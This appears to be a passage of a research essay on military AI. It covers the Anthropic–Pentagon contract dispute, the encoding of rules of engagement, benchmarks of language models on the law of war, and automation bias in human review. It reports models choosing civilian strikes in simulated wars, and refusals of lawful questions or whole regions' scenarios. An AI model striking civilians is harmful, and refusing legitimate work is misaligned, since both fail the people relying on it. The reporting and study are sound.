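A supplier can also try to impose limits by contract. The AI company Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon for intelligence analysis, operational planning and other work. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive asked to keep mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons out of its contracts.

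His objection to fully autonomous weapons is almost entirely practical. He considers today's most advanced AI systems "simply not reliable enough", wants guardrails that do not yet exist, and offered to help the department improve reliability. He also writes that such weapons "may prove critical" to national defence one day. If the systems and guardrails became good enough, most of his objection would no longer apply. He objects to mass domestic surveillance on principle, as incompatible with democratic values, so more accurate systems would not resolve that objection.

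The limit was also narrower than the strict view, since it would have let Claude help rank targets for a person who approved them in a hurry.

The department demanded permission for any lawful use. Common Dreams quotes its spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying that no company would "dictate the terms" of the department's operational decisions. He has a point about accountability, since voters can remove a government but not a software company's board. A commander also can't stop mid-operation to argue about a contract. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may decline the government's business but objects to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

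However, requiring uses to be "lawful" does not resolve the objection about weapons, because US policy does not require a person to approve each engagement, so a fully autonomous weapon could be a lawful use. Amodei denied wanting any role in operations. *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) describes the two limits as covering broad areas of use, not particular operations.

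On 27 February and 3 March 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Hegseth designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". Amodei says the government had never before applied that label to an American company. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Trump and Hegseth also ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

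In a June memorandum, the White House made the government's position general policy. It told agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly violate its AI policy, which includes the rule that no supplier may be able to disable or block a system. The requirement also covers subcontractors. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year. Breaking Defense reads the termination requirement as aimed at companies that restrict how the government uses their AI, and notes that an exception could cover Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, which the National Security Agency was using.

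A supplier could, however, forbid a use by contract and go to court if the government broke the agreement, without having any technical means to stop the use. Soldiers would then never lose the tool in mid-operation. The memorandum's wording about preventing use does not clearly rule out such a term, but a company that insisted on one would be taking a risk.

### Two designations, two rulings

The government had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. In August the California court set aside the designation made under the statute on sabotage by an "adversary". It also found that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking publicly (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

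On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The statute behind that designation covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product, and the majority held that the person need not be hostile. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes two pieces of evidence: researchers at one agency had put questions to Claude that it would not answer, and Anthropic had said that a possible operation would breach its terms of use. The department feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during active operations. The dissenting judge thought that this statute required malicious intent too.

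The majority also reasoned that Anthropic's training of the model could constrain operations even if the company had no access to it afterwards, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. This reasoning applies to training as well as contracts, so a developer might count as a supply-chain risk solely because it trained a model to refuse to pick human targets without a person's approval.

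The Pentagon and Anthropic still describe the limits differently. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) relays a November CNBC interview in which Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. Amodei's two statements mention neither limit.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials filed a brief in support, arguing that no company can promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the department dislikes may lead to a designation (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). Catholic theologians also filed in support, making the moral argument that the company's position conforms with Catholic teaching. The government opposed a rehearing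 on 18 November. The court had not yet decided when Morse (2026) wrote *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* two days later, but he expected the full court to take the case. Until the court decides, the department can keep ordering contractors to remove Claude from their work for it.

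## How much of the rules of engagement can be put into code

A program can test some ROE, but a single order usually mixes those with rules it cannot test. Suppose the uncrewed patrol boat receives this order: "Until noon, inside area X, you may fire to disable any vessel that shows hostile intent." A program can check the time with a clock and the area with a chart, but no instrument measures hostile intent, which is a conclusion about what the other crew is about to do.

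The table runs from the rules that are easiest to encode to the hardest.

| Kind of rule | What a program can check | Data it needs | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on place, time and weapon | Whether the position, time and weapon fall within the limits | A chart, a clock, positions with their margins of error | Where to set the limits |
| Protected places | Whether the target or the area of damage touches a listed site | Current coordinates, the weapon's radius of effect | Whether an unlisted place deserves protection, or a listed one has changed its use |
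| Permissions held at higher levels | Whether an approval exists, comes from the right commander, covers this action and remains in force | Signed approvals, a table of who holds which authority | Whether to grant the approval |
| Positive identification | Whether the required sensors agree and the certainty passes a threshold | Sensor readings, error rates from realistic tests, how common hostile objects are in the area | How much certainty is enough |
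| Hostile intent, necessity and proportionality | Whether listed warning signs are present, whether a warning came first, whether a casualty estimate exceeds a cap | The other vessel's track, a log of warnings, estimates of who is nearby | The conclusion itself |

Even the easiest rules to code need some interpretation. "Inside area X" could refer to the boat, the target or the place where the shot lands, and a programmer has to ask which. Once somebody has answered, the software can check the rule with arithmetic.

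A program can also check a list of protected places, but somebody has to keep the list current because a place's status can change. Soldiers often call bridges, ports and power stations "dual-use", but Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, points out that the law has no such category. An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage. A railway station might therefore become a lawful target when troop trains start using it and stop being one when they leave.

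Software may help most with permissions held at higher levels. If the operation's commander has kept the authority to approve disabling fire, a program can check for that commander's signed approval every time, even when a captain forgets that it is required.

### Words without a fixed edge

Philosophers of law call a word "open-textured" if its definition does not settle every new case. "Excessive", "imminent" and "necessary" are all open-textured. Whether force is necessary depends, for example, on whether a warning would be enough, and nobody can list in advance every situation in which it would be.

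"Proportionality" is also hard to encode because it refers to two different tests. In self-defence, force may exceed the attacker's in means and intensity, but its nature, duration and scope must not go beyond what the defence requires. In an attack, proportionality means comparing expected civilian harm with military advantage. If a programmer encodes one test where the ROE mean the other, the program will apply the wrong rule, even if it is well written.

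The test for attacks could be written as

> expected civilian harm ≤ *k* × expected military advantage

but this needs a common unit for dead civilians and destroyed radars, and somebody has to choose *k*. Arkin's ethical governor had the same gap, since it took the acceptable level of carnage as an input.

Armed forces do use numbers for the narrower purpose of deciding who must approve a strike. Drinkall describes the US "non-combatant casualty value", the number of civilian deaths that planners expect from a strike. If it exceeds a set threshold, the Secretary of Defense or the President must approve the strike. The thresholds are often classified, but the legal scholar Gregory McNeal pieced two together from leaked documents and testimony: 30 expected deaths in Iraq during the 2003 invasion, and reportedly 35 for urban strikes in Afghanistan in 2008.

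A program can easily apply such a threshold once it has an estimate of civilian deaths. But the threshold determines only who decides on the strike, not whether the strike is lawful. A strike expected to kill 29 civilians to destroy one truck would fall below the threshold but is probably unlawful, while a strike expected to kill 31 might be lawful if the target were important enough.

A commander can still replace an imprecise word with a number when the number only narrows what the force may do. "No attack if anybody expects civilian deaths" is stricter than the law and much easier to encode, although somebody still has to judge whether to expect deaths. The software will then sometimes block an attack that a lawyer would have approved. That may be acceptable for a planned strike, but in self-defence a crew can die because the software blocked its fire.

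### Rules that conflict or change

Two rules can each be clear and still conflict. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) sets up an artificial case in which an autonomous weapon weighs force protection against proportionality. The weapon is more likely to engage if the shot would do more to protect friendly forces, and more likely to have permission if the shot scores better on proportionality. When friendly troops are in danger and civilians are nearby, the first measure favors firing and the second counts against it.

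The decision to fire can then depend on the weights. Suppose a shot scores 0.9 for protecting the force and 0.3 for proportionality, and the weapon fires if the weighted average reaches 0.5. With equal weights, the average is 0.60 and the weapon fires. If proportionality counts for 70% of the total, the average is 0.48 and it doesn't fire. The facts are the same in both cases, so whoever chose the weights has in effect made the decision. A flat prohibition, such as those in Arkin's governor, prevents a high score for protecting the force from offsetting a low score for proportionality, but only if the program can already tell that the attack would be disproportionate.

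In their method for checking mission orders, Brutzman and colleagues assume that the mission plan has already resolved any competing priorities. They mention another logical method that can represent such conflicts directly, but warn that its extra detail may make the orders harder for a commander to follow. This drawback matters because part of the appeal of encoding rules is that a commander can read them.

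Rules also change. The Lieber Institute post on military AI counts the flexibility of ROE as a strength, but that holds only if every machine receives the change. Suppose the patrol boat leaves harbour with permission for disabling fire, a ceasefire begins at two in the afternoon, and enemy jamming keeps the new rules from reaching the boat. At three the boat's checker, working as programmed, tests a shot against that morning's rules and permits it. An expiry time on permissions would limit the damage, but if the commander sets it very short, the boat will keep losing permissions it needs.

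Lost messages cause the same trouble for human crews, but a crew may hear about the ceasefire on the radio or notice that nobody else is shooting.

### Right logic, wrong input

A checker can also apply the right rule correctly to a false fact. The following example is invented.

An area contains 1,000 objects, of which 20 are hostile. A classifier (software that sorts objects into types) flags 95% of the hostile objects and 2% of the others as hostile. The rule is "engage only if classified hostile".

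- Of the 20 hostile objects it flags 19.
- Of the 980 harmless objects it flags 2%, or about 20.

The machine may therefore engage about 39 objects, about half of which are harmless. It is wrong about half the time even though it follows the rule every time, and the logs would show full compliance.

The trouble comes from the rarity of hostile objects. If *h* is the share of objects that are hostile, *s* the share of hostile objects that the classifier flags and *f* the share of harmless ones that it flags, then

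> share of flags that are right = *h* × *s* ÷ (*h* × *s* + (1 − *h*) × *f*)

The same classifier gives very different results as *h* changes:

| Hostile objects in 1,000 | Hostile objects flagged | Harmless objects flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | About 20 | 49% |
| 200 | 190 | 16 | 92% |
| 500 | 475 | 10 | 98% |

When a developer tests the classifier on pictures, half of which show hostile objects, 98% of its flags are right. A commander who relies on that figure in a crowded strait, where most objects are harmless, will greatly overestimate how many flags are right. To get 95% of its flags right in the top row of the table, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one in 1,000 harmless objects.

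Requiring a second sensor to agree makes flags much more reliable. If the second sensor has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, both sensors will flag about 18 of the 20 hostile objects and, on average, fewer than one harmless one. About 98% of the double flags would then be correct, but the system would miss one more hostile object than with a single sensor. ROE already use a similar check when they require identification by a combination of means.

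But mistakes are often not independent. Fog can obscure two cameras at once, and an enemy can fool several sensors. In Brutzman and colleagues' hospital ship scenario, every robot in a swarm could detect the false signals accurately, agree with the others and attack the wrong ship.

### Language models and the text of the rules

A language model seems to offer a way to handle open-textured words such as "excessive", which are hard to put into code, because it can take a description of a situation and apply the word roughly as a lawyer would. Researchers have begun to test whether models can state the rules correctly and whether they follow them.

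Language models know the US military's legal and ethical rules fairly well. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested them with multiple-choice questions based on clauses from the Pentagon's law of war manual, a Marine Corps teaching text on rules of engagement and the US military's ethics regulation. Three families of language models wrote the questions, and people checked every one. The final set has 519 questions with three options each, so guessing would score about 33%. Average scores ranged from 81.1% for Mistral 7B, a small open model, to 95.4% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. The paper reports testing 21 models, but its results table lists 20.

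In one of the sample questions behind these scores, a unit has identified a target, an attack would probably kill 15 civilians, and the military advantage is "significant" according to intelligence. The correct option is that the attack may proceed only if the expected harm is not excessive and the unit takes feasible precautions. This repeats the legal test without applying it, so the question measures knowledge of the rule. None of the options says whether 15 deaths would be excessive for this target, which a commander would need to know. The sample questions also cover other subjects, such as a general's financial disclosure form.

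So a score of 95% is good evidence that a model can recognise the rule in a list of three. Johns and colleagues found the models more reliable at spotting stated facts and constraints than at weighing competing values or applying proportionality under uncertainty. They consider it premature to use general-purpose models for military decision support without further controls.

Models can also recognise plainly unlawful requests. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) reports an experiment by Mavi, Găitan and Coronado, who gave eight models 322 prompts written to elicit violations of the law of war, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most models refused more than 90% of the prompts, and GPT-4o refused more than 98%.

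### The same models in a simulated war

Drinkall, at the Oxford Internet Institute, ran 90 simulated crises, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. In each simulation, one model played six anonymous countries in an air conflict set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. Over 14 turns, each country chose up to three actions per turn from a list of 30. The list included diplomacy, cyber operations and strikes on five military, five dual-use and five civilian targets, with a hospital and a refugee camp among the civilian targets.

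| Model | Simulations with at least one strike on a civilian target | Average civilian strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 |
| Gemini-2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 |

These strikes were a small share of all actions, since six countries taking three actions a turn can take up to 252 in a simulation. Still, a model that almost always refuses requests for help with a war crime chose to commit one in about a third of its simulated wars. The two experiments differ in many ways, so the comparison is loose. The model may refuse blunt requests because they resemble the examples developers use to train models to refuse, but treat "strike civilian hospital" on a long menu as a move in a game. The menu may also have encouraged the behaviour, because a real staff would not offer a commander a refugee camp as a target.

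The strikes also became more harmful as the crises went on. Drinkall gave each civilian and dual-use target a casualty figure, averaged from three real incidents. The mean figure for the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. He uses the figures to compare models, not as forecasts, which is sensible because each is based on so few incidents.

Ordinary code would have been enough to prevent this particular failure. Five of the actions were explicitly named as civilian strikes, and a five-line constraint checker could have blocked them all. The experiment is therefore a better argument against relying on a language model to check its own actions than against encoding rules. Outside a simulation, however, buildings are not already labeled, so a checker would depend on their being classified correctly first.

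### Failing to notice that a rule applies

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, preprint, March 2026) tested newer models in more realistic situations. Its 136 scenarios are based on conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries and places removed. They include legal problems such as human shields, heritage sites and military targets next to protected buildings. Each model had to recommend a course of action. Military law experts had broken the legal principles down into checklists, and three language models checked each recommendation against them and voted.

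| Model | Legal constraints that the model identified | Recommendations that complied with the law | Scenarios refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.4% | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 84.1% | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5% | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.3% | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 75.4% | 79.0% | 2.9% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 70.1% | 75.6% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.2% | 38.5% | 0.7% |
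| Phi-3 Mini | 28.7% | 35.0% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.4% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

Disproportionate force accounted for 38% of the violations, and attacks on protected sites accounted for 27%. The second figure is more surprising, because an ordinary program with a good list of protected sites can check for them relatively easily.

Li and colleagues conclude that most violations happen because the model fails to identify a constraint that applies. Their main evidence is that models which identify more constraints also comply more often. This is suggestive, but larger models are probably better at both for other reasons. A second result also supports their conclusion. When five of the models reasoned step by step before answering, compliance rose by 3.8 percentage points on average, and the reasoning often included a check on whether the target was a protected site.

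The three small models at the bottom are the least fit to interpret ROE, but they are the kind a drone would have to rely on if it lost contact with its base, because larger models don't fit on board. Li and colleagues ran them on a gaming laptop, then compressed them from 16 bits per stored number to 4 to save memory. Compliance fell to between 7.5% and 14.5%, and the compressed models still averaged 17 to 20 seconds per decision, against a limit of five.

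One weakness of the judging is that all three judges, GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, were also among the models tested. Li and colleagues checked five possible judges against human experts on 27 scenarios. With the checklists, the judges agreed with the experts 88.9% of the time on average. Without the checklists, they agreed 71.1% of the time and wrongly marked 20% of the lawful decisions as unlawful.

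This last comparison is perhaps the most useful result for encoding, because software applied the law much better after experts had turned it into specific questions. Writing such questions is a kind of encoding, and it works for harder rules than those that can be checked with a map and a clock. But preparing each scenario took three to five hours of fact-checking and expert annotation. A headquarters planning next week's strikes might have time for this, but the crew of a patrol boat facing an unknown vessel would not.

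### Measuring how hard a situation is

Some patrols are harder than others for an autonomous system to handle ethically, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has a programme called ASIMOV that aims to measure how hard a given situation is. (An unrelated set of robot safety tests has the same name.) *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) reports a result on the same problem. It credits DARPA with funding the work but does not name the programme, so the connection to ASIMOV is likely but unconfirmed.

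REBAR is a method for testing a drone in simulation:

1. The testers break five broad principles, such as reliability, down into 135 things that a computer can observe, for example whether the drone detected a certain vehicle.
2. They describe a mission in ordinary language. Software converts it into settings for the simulator and produces many variations.
3. A table rates each condition for difficulty on a scale up to 100. In the sample table for detecting vehicles, the conditions are rain, fog, altitude and the time from solar noon.
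4. The lowest of these ratings becomes the difficulty of the task.
5. If the drone succeeds, it scores that difficulty. A separate "confidence" figure gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

In the paper's example, a drone flies at 3,000 metres, five hours from solar noon, in light fog and very light rain. The rain has the lowest rating, 20, so the whole task rates 20. This is a cautious way to certify a drone, because success in thick fog on a dry day is no evidence that it can operate in rain.

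It would be a dangerous way to recognise a hard case during a mission. With the same table, the thickest fog on a dry day rates only 10, because dry weather counts as easy. A drone that decides when to ask for help should use the highest rating instead. If it has passed its tests at 40, it should continue alone only while every condition rates 40 or less.

The score can also mislead a buyer who ignores the confidence figure, because a drone can score higher by failing a task. In a worked example, a drone faces two tasks rated 30 and 80. If it succeeds at both, its combined score is 30. If it fails the easier one, its score rises to 80 and its confidence drops to 50%.

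For a first trial, Diller and colleagues had a simulated drone search for military equipment such as a mobile radar. They ran 215 set-ups that differed in the direction of approach, how well the target was hidden, and the density and proximity of civilians. The drone was good at telling military objects from civilians and usually completed its mission, but it often marked targets when bystanders were close, even in set-ups rated as easy. They conclude that nobody should use it where civilians are likely to be.

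This drone evidently detected the civilians but did not use that information. A distance rule in a constraint checker might fix that, which gives some support to encoding the rules. The result gives less support to the idea of a difficulty score, since a low score did not mean that the drone would behave well.

### Refuse or refer

Engineers have a good reply to most of these objections. Software can enforce the boundaries, lists and permissions, and refuse everything else or refer it to a person, so it does not have to decide whether 15 deaths are excessive. The invented checker for the patrol boat had a line for this, and Johns and colleagues propose something similar, a separate program that flags uncertainty and passes the case to a human.

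Referring decisions to an operator works well in the classifier example. If the rule changes from "engage if classified hostile" to "refer if classified hostile", an operator looks at 39 objects instead of 1,000. If the operator judges them correctly, the 20 harmless ones are safe, but the classifier still misses one hostile object.

Holding fire in doubtful cases is not always safe, however. The navy loses a boat at worst when the vessel is uncrewed, but the crew of a ship may be killed if its missile defence does not fire.

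The reply also depends on the system being able to recognise a hard case. That is easy when the difficulty shows in the data, as with an identification score of 0.80 or an expired approval. In the hospital ship scenario, the sensors agree and the score is high because the enemy has made the case look easy, so the data give the system no sign that it is hard.

Language models have not shown much sign of recognising hard cases either. Li and colleagues removed sentences from their scenarios at random. Claude Opus 4.6's decision-quality score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.84 with full information to 0.74 with 40% missing and 0.52 with 60% missing. When more than 40% was missing, the models did not consistently become more cautious or ask for clarification. They tended to decide using whatever remained, for example by comparing troop numbers after the information on terrain and civilians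 had been removed. Contradictory reports lowered the score more than missing information did. With 40% of the information in conflict, the same model scored 0.48, and models often followed one report and ignored the other.

The scale gives points for choosing targets, allocating forces, timing and protecting one's own troops, but none for asking a question, so those scores alone do not prove a lack of caution. The finding about caution comes from reading the models' answers, and the paper does not count how many asked for help.

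When models do refuse, they often refuse the wrong things. The three commercial models rejected every scenario linked to the Arab–Israeli conflict, while no model rejected any set in the former Soviet Union, although Li and colleagues consider the two groups equally violent. In the test by Johns and colleagues, words such as "engage" appeared to trigger some refusals of lawful questions. A system that referred cases to its commander in this way would refer those on sensitive topics but decide the difficult cases itself.

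Basing referral on facts outside the model is safer than relying on the model's own estimate of its uncertainty. An ordinary program can refer a case to a human whenever two sources give different numbers of civilians, a required field is empty, a protected site is within a set distance, or the weather is worse than in any test the system has passed. These triggers would catch many of the missing and contradictory reports that the models handled badly in WARBENCH, but they would miss a convincing decoy or a danger that nobody thought to list.

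To test the reply properly, experts would first sort cases into those the software may settle and those it must refer. The test would then count the hard cases the software settled and the easy ones it referred. The published tests mostly don't measure this. Johns and colleagues, for instance, count any answer other than A, B or C as a refusal, and every refusal as a failure, so a model that answered "ask the commander" to the question about the 15 civilians would have failed that question.

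## Whether expert reviewers catch machine errors

Referring doubtful cases to an operator, having experts approve scenarios, and giving a commander the final say over a list of targets all help only if the person judges correctly. If reviewers miss most of the software's errors, adding a reviewer mainly changes who takes the blame for them.

Automation bias comes in two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, as when an operator confirms a fishing boat as a sanctions breaker because the screen labels it one. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system raised no alert, as when a real sanctions breaker passes unnoticed while the operator works through the flagged vessels. An approver who overlooks the missing river crossing in a corps order makes much the same mistake, because nothing on the page indicates that it is missing.

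People also make the opposite error, which researchers call algorithm aversion. They choose their own judgement over a machine's advice even when the machine is more reliable. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites psychological research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. That may be why aversion worries armed forces less than over-trust does, although ignoring a correct warning can also kill people.

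### Patriot and Vincennes

In 2003, US Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft in two separate incidents, killing three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the incidents partly to the system's automated tracking and to the equipment meant to distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy missiles. An error in the automated aid set off a chain of human and machine failures. Units' established practice of leaving the system on its automated settings by default made the problem worse.

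That last detail complicates the usual lesson about over-trust. A crew member who leaves a system on automatic because the unit always does so is following a procedure, and training that person to be more sceptical will not change it. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that if standing orders tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the senior people who wrote the orders.

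The USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner, in 1988. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, who controlled the weapon and were under extreme stress, rejected the identification and relied on their own wrong judgement.

People can cite the Vincennes to argue for more automation and the Patriots to argue for less. Neither case shows how often reviewers make mistakes, and measuring that requires an experiment.

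### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy by the taper of the wing and the shape of the wing tip and tail. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer.

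After each answer, most participants received advice from an adviser described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The adviser either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing. The experimenters chose at random whether the advice was right.

People with a moderate background in AI relied on it most. They changed their answer after AI advice 25% of the time, compared with about 20% for people with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge of AI made people overconfident.

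About half the advice was right, so the share of changes that improved the answer is a better sign of good judgement than how often people changed their answers. Among people who had done badly in practice, this share rose from about 50% for those who knew least about AI to nearly 70% for those who knew most. Knowing about AI therefore seems to help people choose when to follow advice, at least if they are not very good at the task.

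This was a survey of the public, so Kahn and colleagues repeated it in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey aged 25 or under who had been to university. The main results come from the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
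| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, as a share of rounds in which the AI advice was wrong (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not change their answer when the AI advice was right, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The third row comes closest to what a commander would want to know. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it about one time in 12, and members of the public more than one time in six.

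With only two possible answers, a guess is right half the time. The civilians scored close to that, so they had little reason to prefer their own answer. The cadets could do the task. Skill does not seem to explain the whole gap, which remains after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores. But the cadets were volunteers, fewer than half of those invited, and they took the test three years after the civilians, when many more people had used AI. Kahn and colleagues think military education helped but acknowledge that they cannot prove it.

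The 44.4% in the last row probably includes many rounds in which correct advice agreed with a correct first answer, so there was nothing to change. The paper describes the analysis as limited to rounds in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but its table uses 516 rounds, which is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice. The cadets played 2,360 rounds, 44% of them with advice and half of those easy, which makes about 519. The row therefore needs caution as evidence that cadets rejected good advice many times more often than they accepted bad advice. The rate at which they refused a correction they needed could be higher or lower than 44.4%.

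Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had been tested extensively, but whether it was a machine or a person made little difference. Neither factor had much effect on the civilians' answers. The cadets treated test results as a reason for trust, which is sensible if the tests resemble the job. That trust would be misplaced with the hypothetical classifier that did far worse in a crowded strait than in testing.

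The experiment was easier for reviewers than most military work in two ways. All participants answered before seeing the advice, whereas an approver usually starts with the machine's draft. Participants also always had an aircraft to look at and a question to answer, so they could not make an error of omission.

### The Air Force planning trials

The US Air Force has compared people and software on a task much closer to staff work. In 2025 it ran three trials in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Teams of programmers had about two weeks to build tools for battle managers, who match aircraft and weapons to targets.

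AI was very fast in each trial. The Air Force claimed that in the first, AI made decisions about seven times faster than people, with no more mistakes. Major General Robert Claude gave reporters the figures for the second, which appear in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* is the official account of the third.

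| | People | Software | Usable plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Some of the software's were not viable, according to Claude |
| DASH 3 | About 19 minutes | Under a minute | People 48%, best software 97% |

Claude described the mistakes in DASH 2 as subtle, such as failing to allow for the right kind of sensor in particular weather. A reviewer has to know sensors to catch that. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) gives a more positive account of the same trial and describes the software's accuracy as "on par" with people's. It also mentions one tool whose recommendations were valid 70% of the time, and says a single adjustment would have raised that rate above 90%. Because people also make subtle errors, these accounts can all be true.

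The volume of output is a bigger problem for reviewers than the error rate. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. At a minute per solution, one person would need more than 100 hours to read a single tool's output. In practice the person would read only the few solutions that the software ranked highest, so nobody would see a good solution that it had wrongly ranked low.

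The 97% in DASH 3 is remarkable, but it is the score of the best tools compared with typical human performance, and Henley gives no average for all the tools. She also does not say who judged whether a plan was viable. The result would be strong evidence if the judges were a panel of experienced planners who did not know which plans came from software, but much weaker if they were the developers or the operators using the tools. The operators were a mix of junior and senior people, according to SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*.

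Fewer than half of the plans people made were usable. They were working under time pressure, and a reviewer given a finished plan may do better. Still, there is little reason to assume that people who so often produce unworkable plans can reliably recognise one.

Colonel John Ohlund, who led the Air Force team behind the trials, reported that nobody had observed any hallucinations in DASH 3. Breaking Defense contrasted this with the subtle errors in earlier Air Force tests. Both findings can be true, because choosing a sensor that works poorly in fog is bad planning, not a hallucination. The simulation was also unlikely to expose that mistake because it could not fully include weather. Staff introduced airfield closures and delays by hand instead.

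Trust rose as the trial went on. One lieutenant was sceptical at first but came to see some of the output as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good starting point. Henley presents the change as a success, and it may be, but a reviewer still has to find what is missing from such a solution before she can complete it.

Elizabeth Frost, an Air Force research psychologist, makes a stronger claim in Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools*, that human-machine teams will outperform any person or machine working alone. Testing this would require scores for people alone, software alone, and people reviewing the software. The published DASH 3 figures supply the first two. If the best software is already right 97% of the time, a reviewer must find the three bad plans in every 100, and each good plan they reject lowers the team's score.

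An Air Force solicitation for one of the trials, copied on the procurement site BidNet Direct, includes some of the right measurements: how many decisions the human-machine team misses, how accurate its decisions are, and how confident the operator is in the machine's solution. Comparing confidence with accuracy would reveal over-trust directly, since over-trusting operators would be as confident in wrong solutions as in right ones.

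Later trials have so far added evidence mainly about speed. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reports that one battle manager said in May 2026 that their team could complete five or six taskings in the time one used to take, though Ohlund said the analysis was still under way. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes another trial in which researchers collected data on operators' workload. Lower workload could leave operators more attention for checking, or it could mean that they are checking less.

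### Reviewers outside their own field

Staff officers who review AI output may not be experts in its subject, because they may use AI most for work outside their expertise. In the 2024–2025 academic year, the Marine Corps Command and Staff College gave a small number of students a language model during four planning exercises. Chapa and Cantu (2025), in *Human-Machine Planning*, found from surveys and the supplier's usage data that students used it more readily outside their own specialty. An Army artillery officer was much keener to consult it when the exercise made him a logistics or information planner. In the last and largest exercise, many students worked in their own fields, felt little need to consult the model, and often found its answers redundant.

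Chapa and Cantu reasonably take this as a sign of where the tool is most valuable, since a novice gains more from a competent summary than a specialist does. But the artilleryman playing a logistics planner is also the person least likely to notice a wrong fuel estimate. Chapa and Cantu did not test this, so it is an inference from their finding. The medical officer who ran a simulated corps headquarters with AI help was in the same position.

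The US Army's doctrine writers, who are not necessarily experts on each subject they write about, now routinely use AI to find patterns in reports and to draft text, which they take to specialists for checking. In Task & Purpose's *Your next Army Field Manual might be written with AI*, Lieutenant Colonel Scott McMahan says that the most common hallucination he and his colleagues see is an invented source, such as a 1994 article attributed to a colonel who never wrote it.

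An invented article is also among the easiest errors to catch, because anybody can search for it and find that it does not exist. The errors that reviewers report most often may be the ones they are best at finding. Reviewers would be more likely to miss a software summary that gets a real article slightly wrong, and errors they miss are not counted.

Different reviewers can check different things, roughly as follows.

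| Reviewer | Can usually check | Often cannot check | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario writer | Whether the draft makes students practise the required tasks | Technical details from another branch, or whether the simulator file matches the text | The list of required tasks beside the draft |
| Operator | Whether the image or track fits the label | What the software filtered out, or how reliable its score is in today's conditions | Raw sensor data, including some contacts the software dismissed |
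| Legal adviser | Which rule applies and who holds the authority | Whether the building is what the file calls it, or whether the casualty estimate is right | The source and date of each stated fact |
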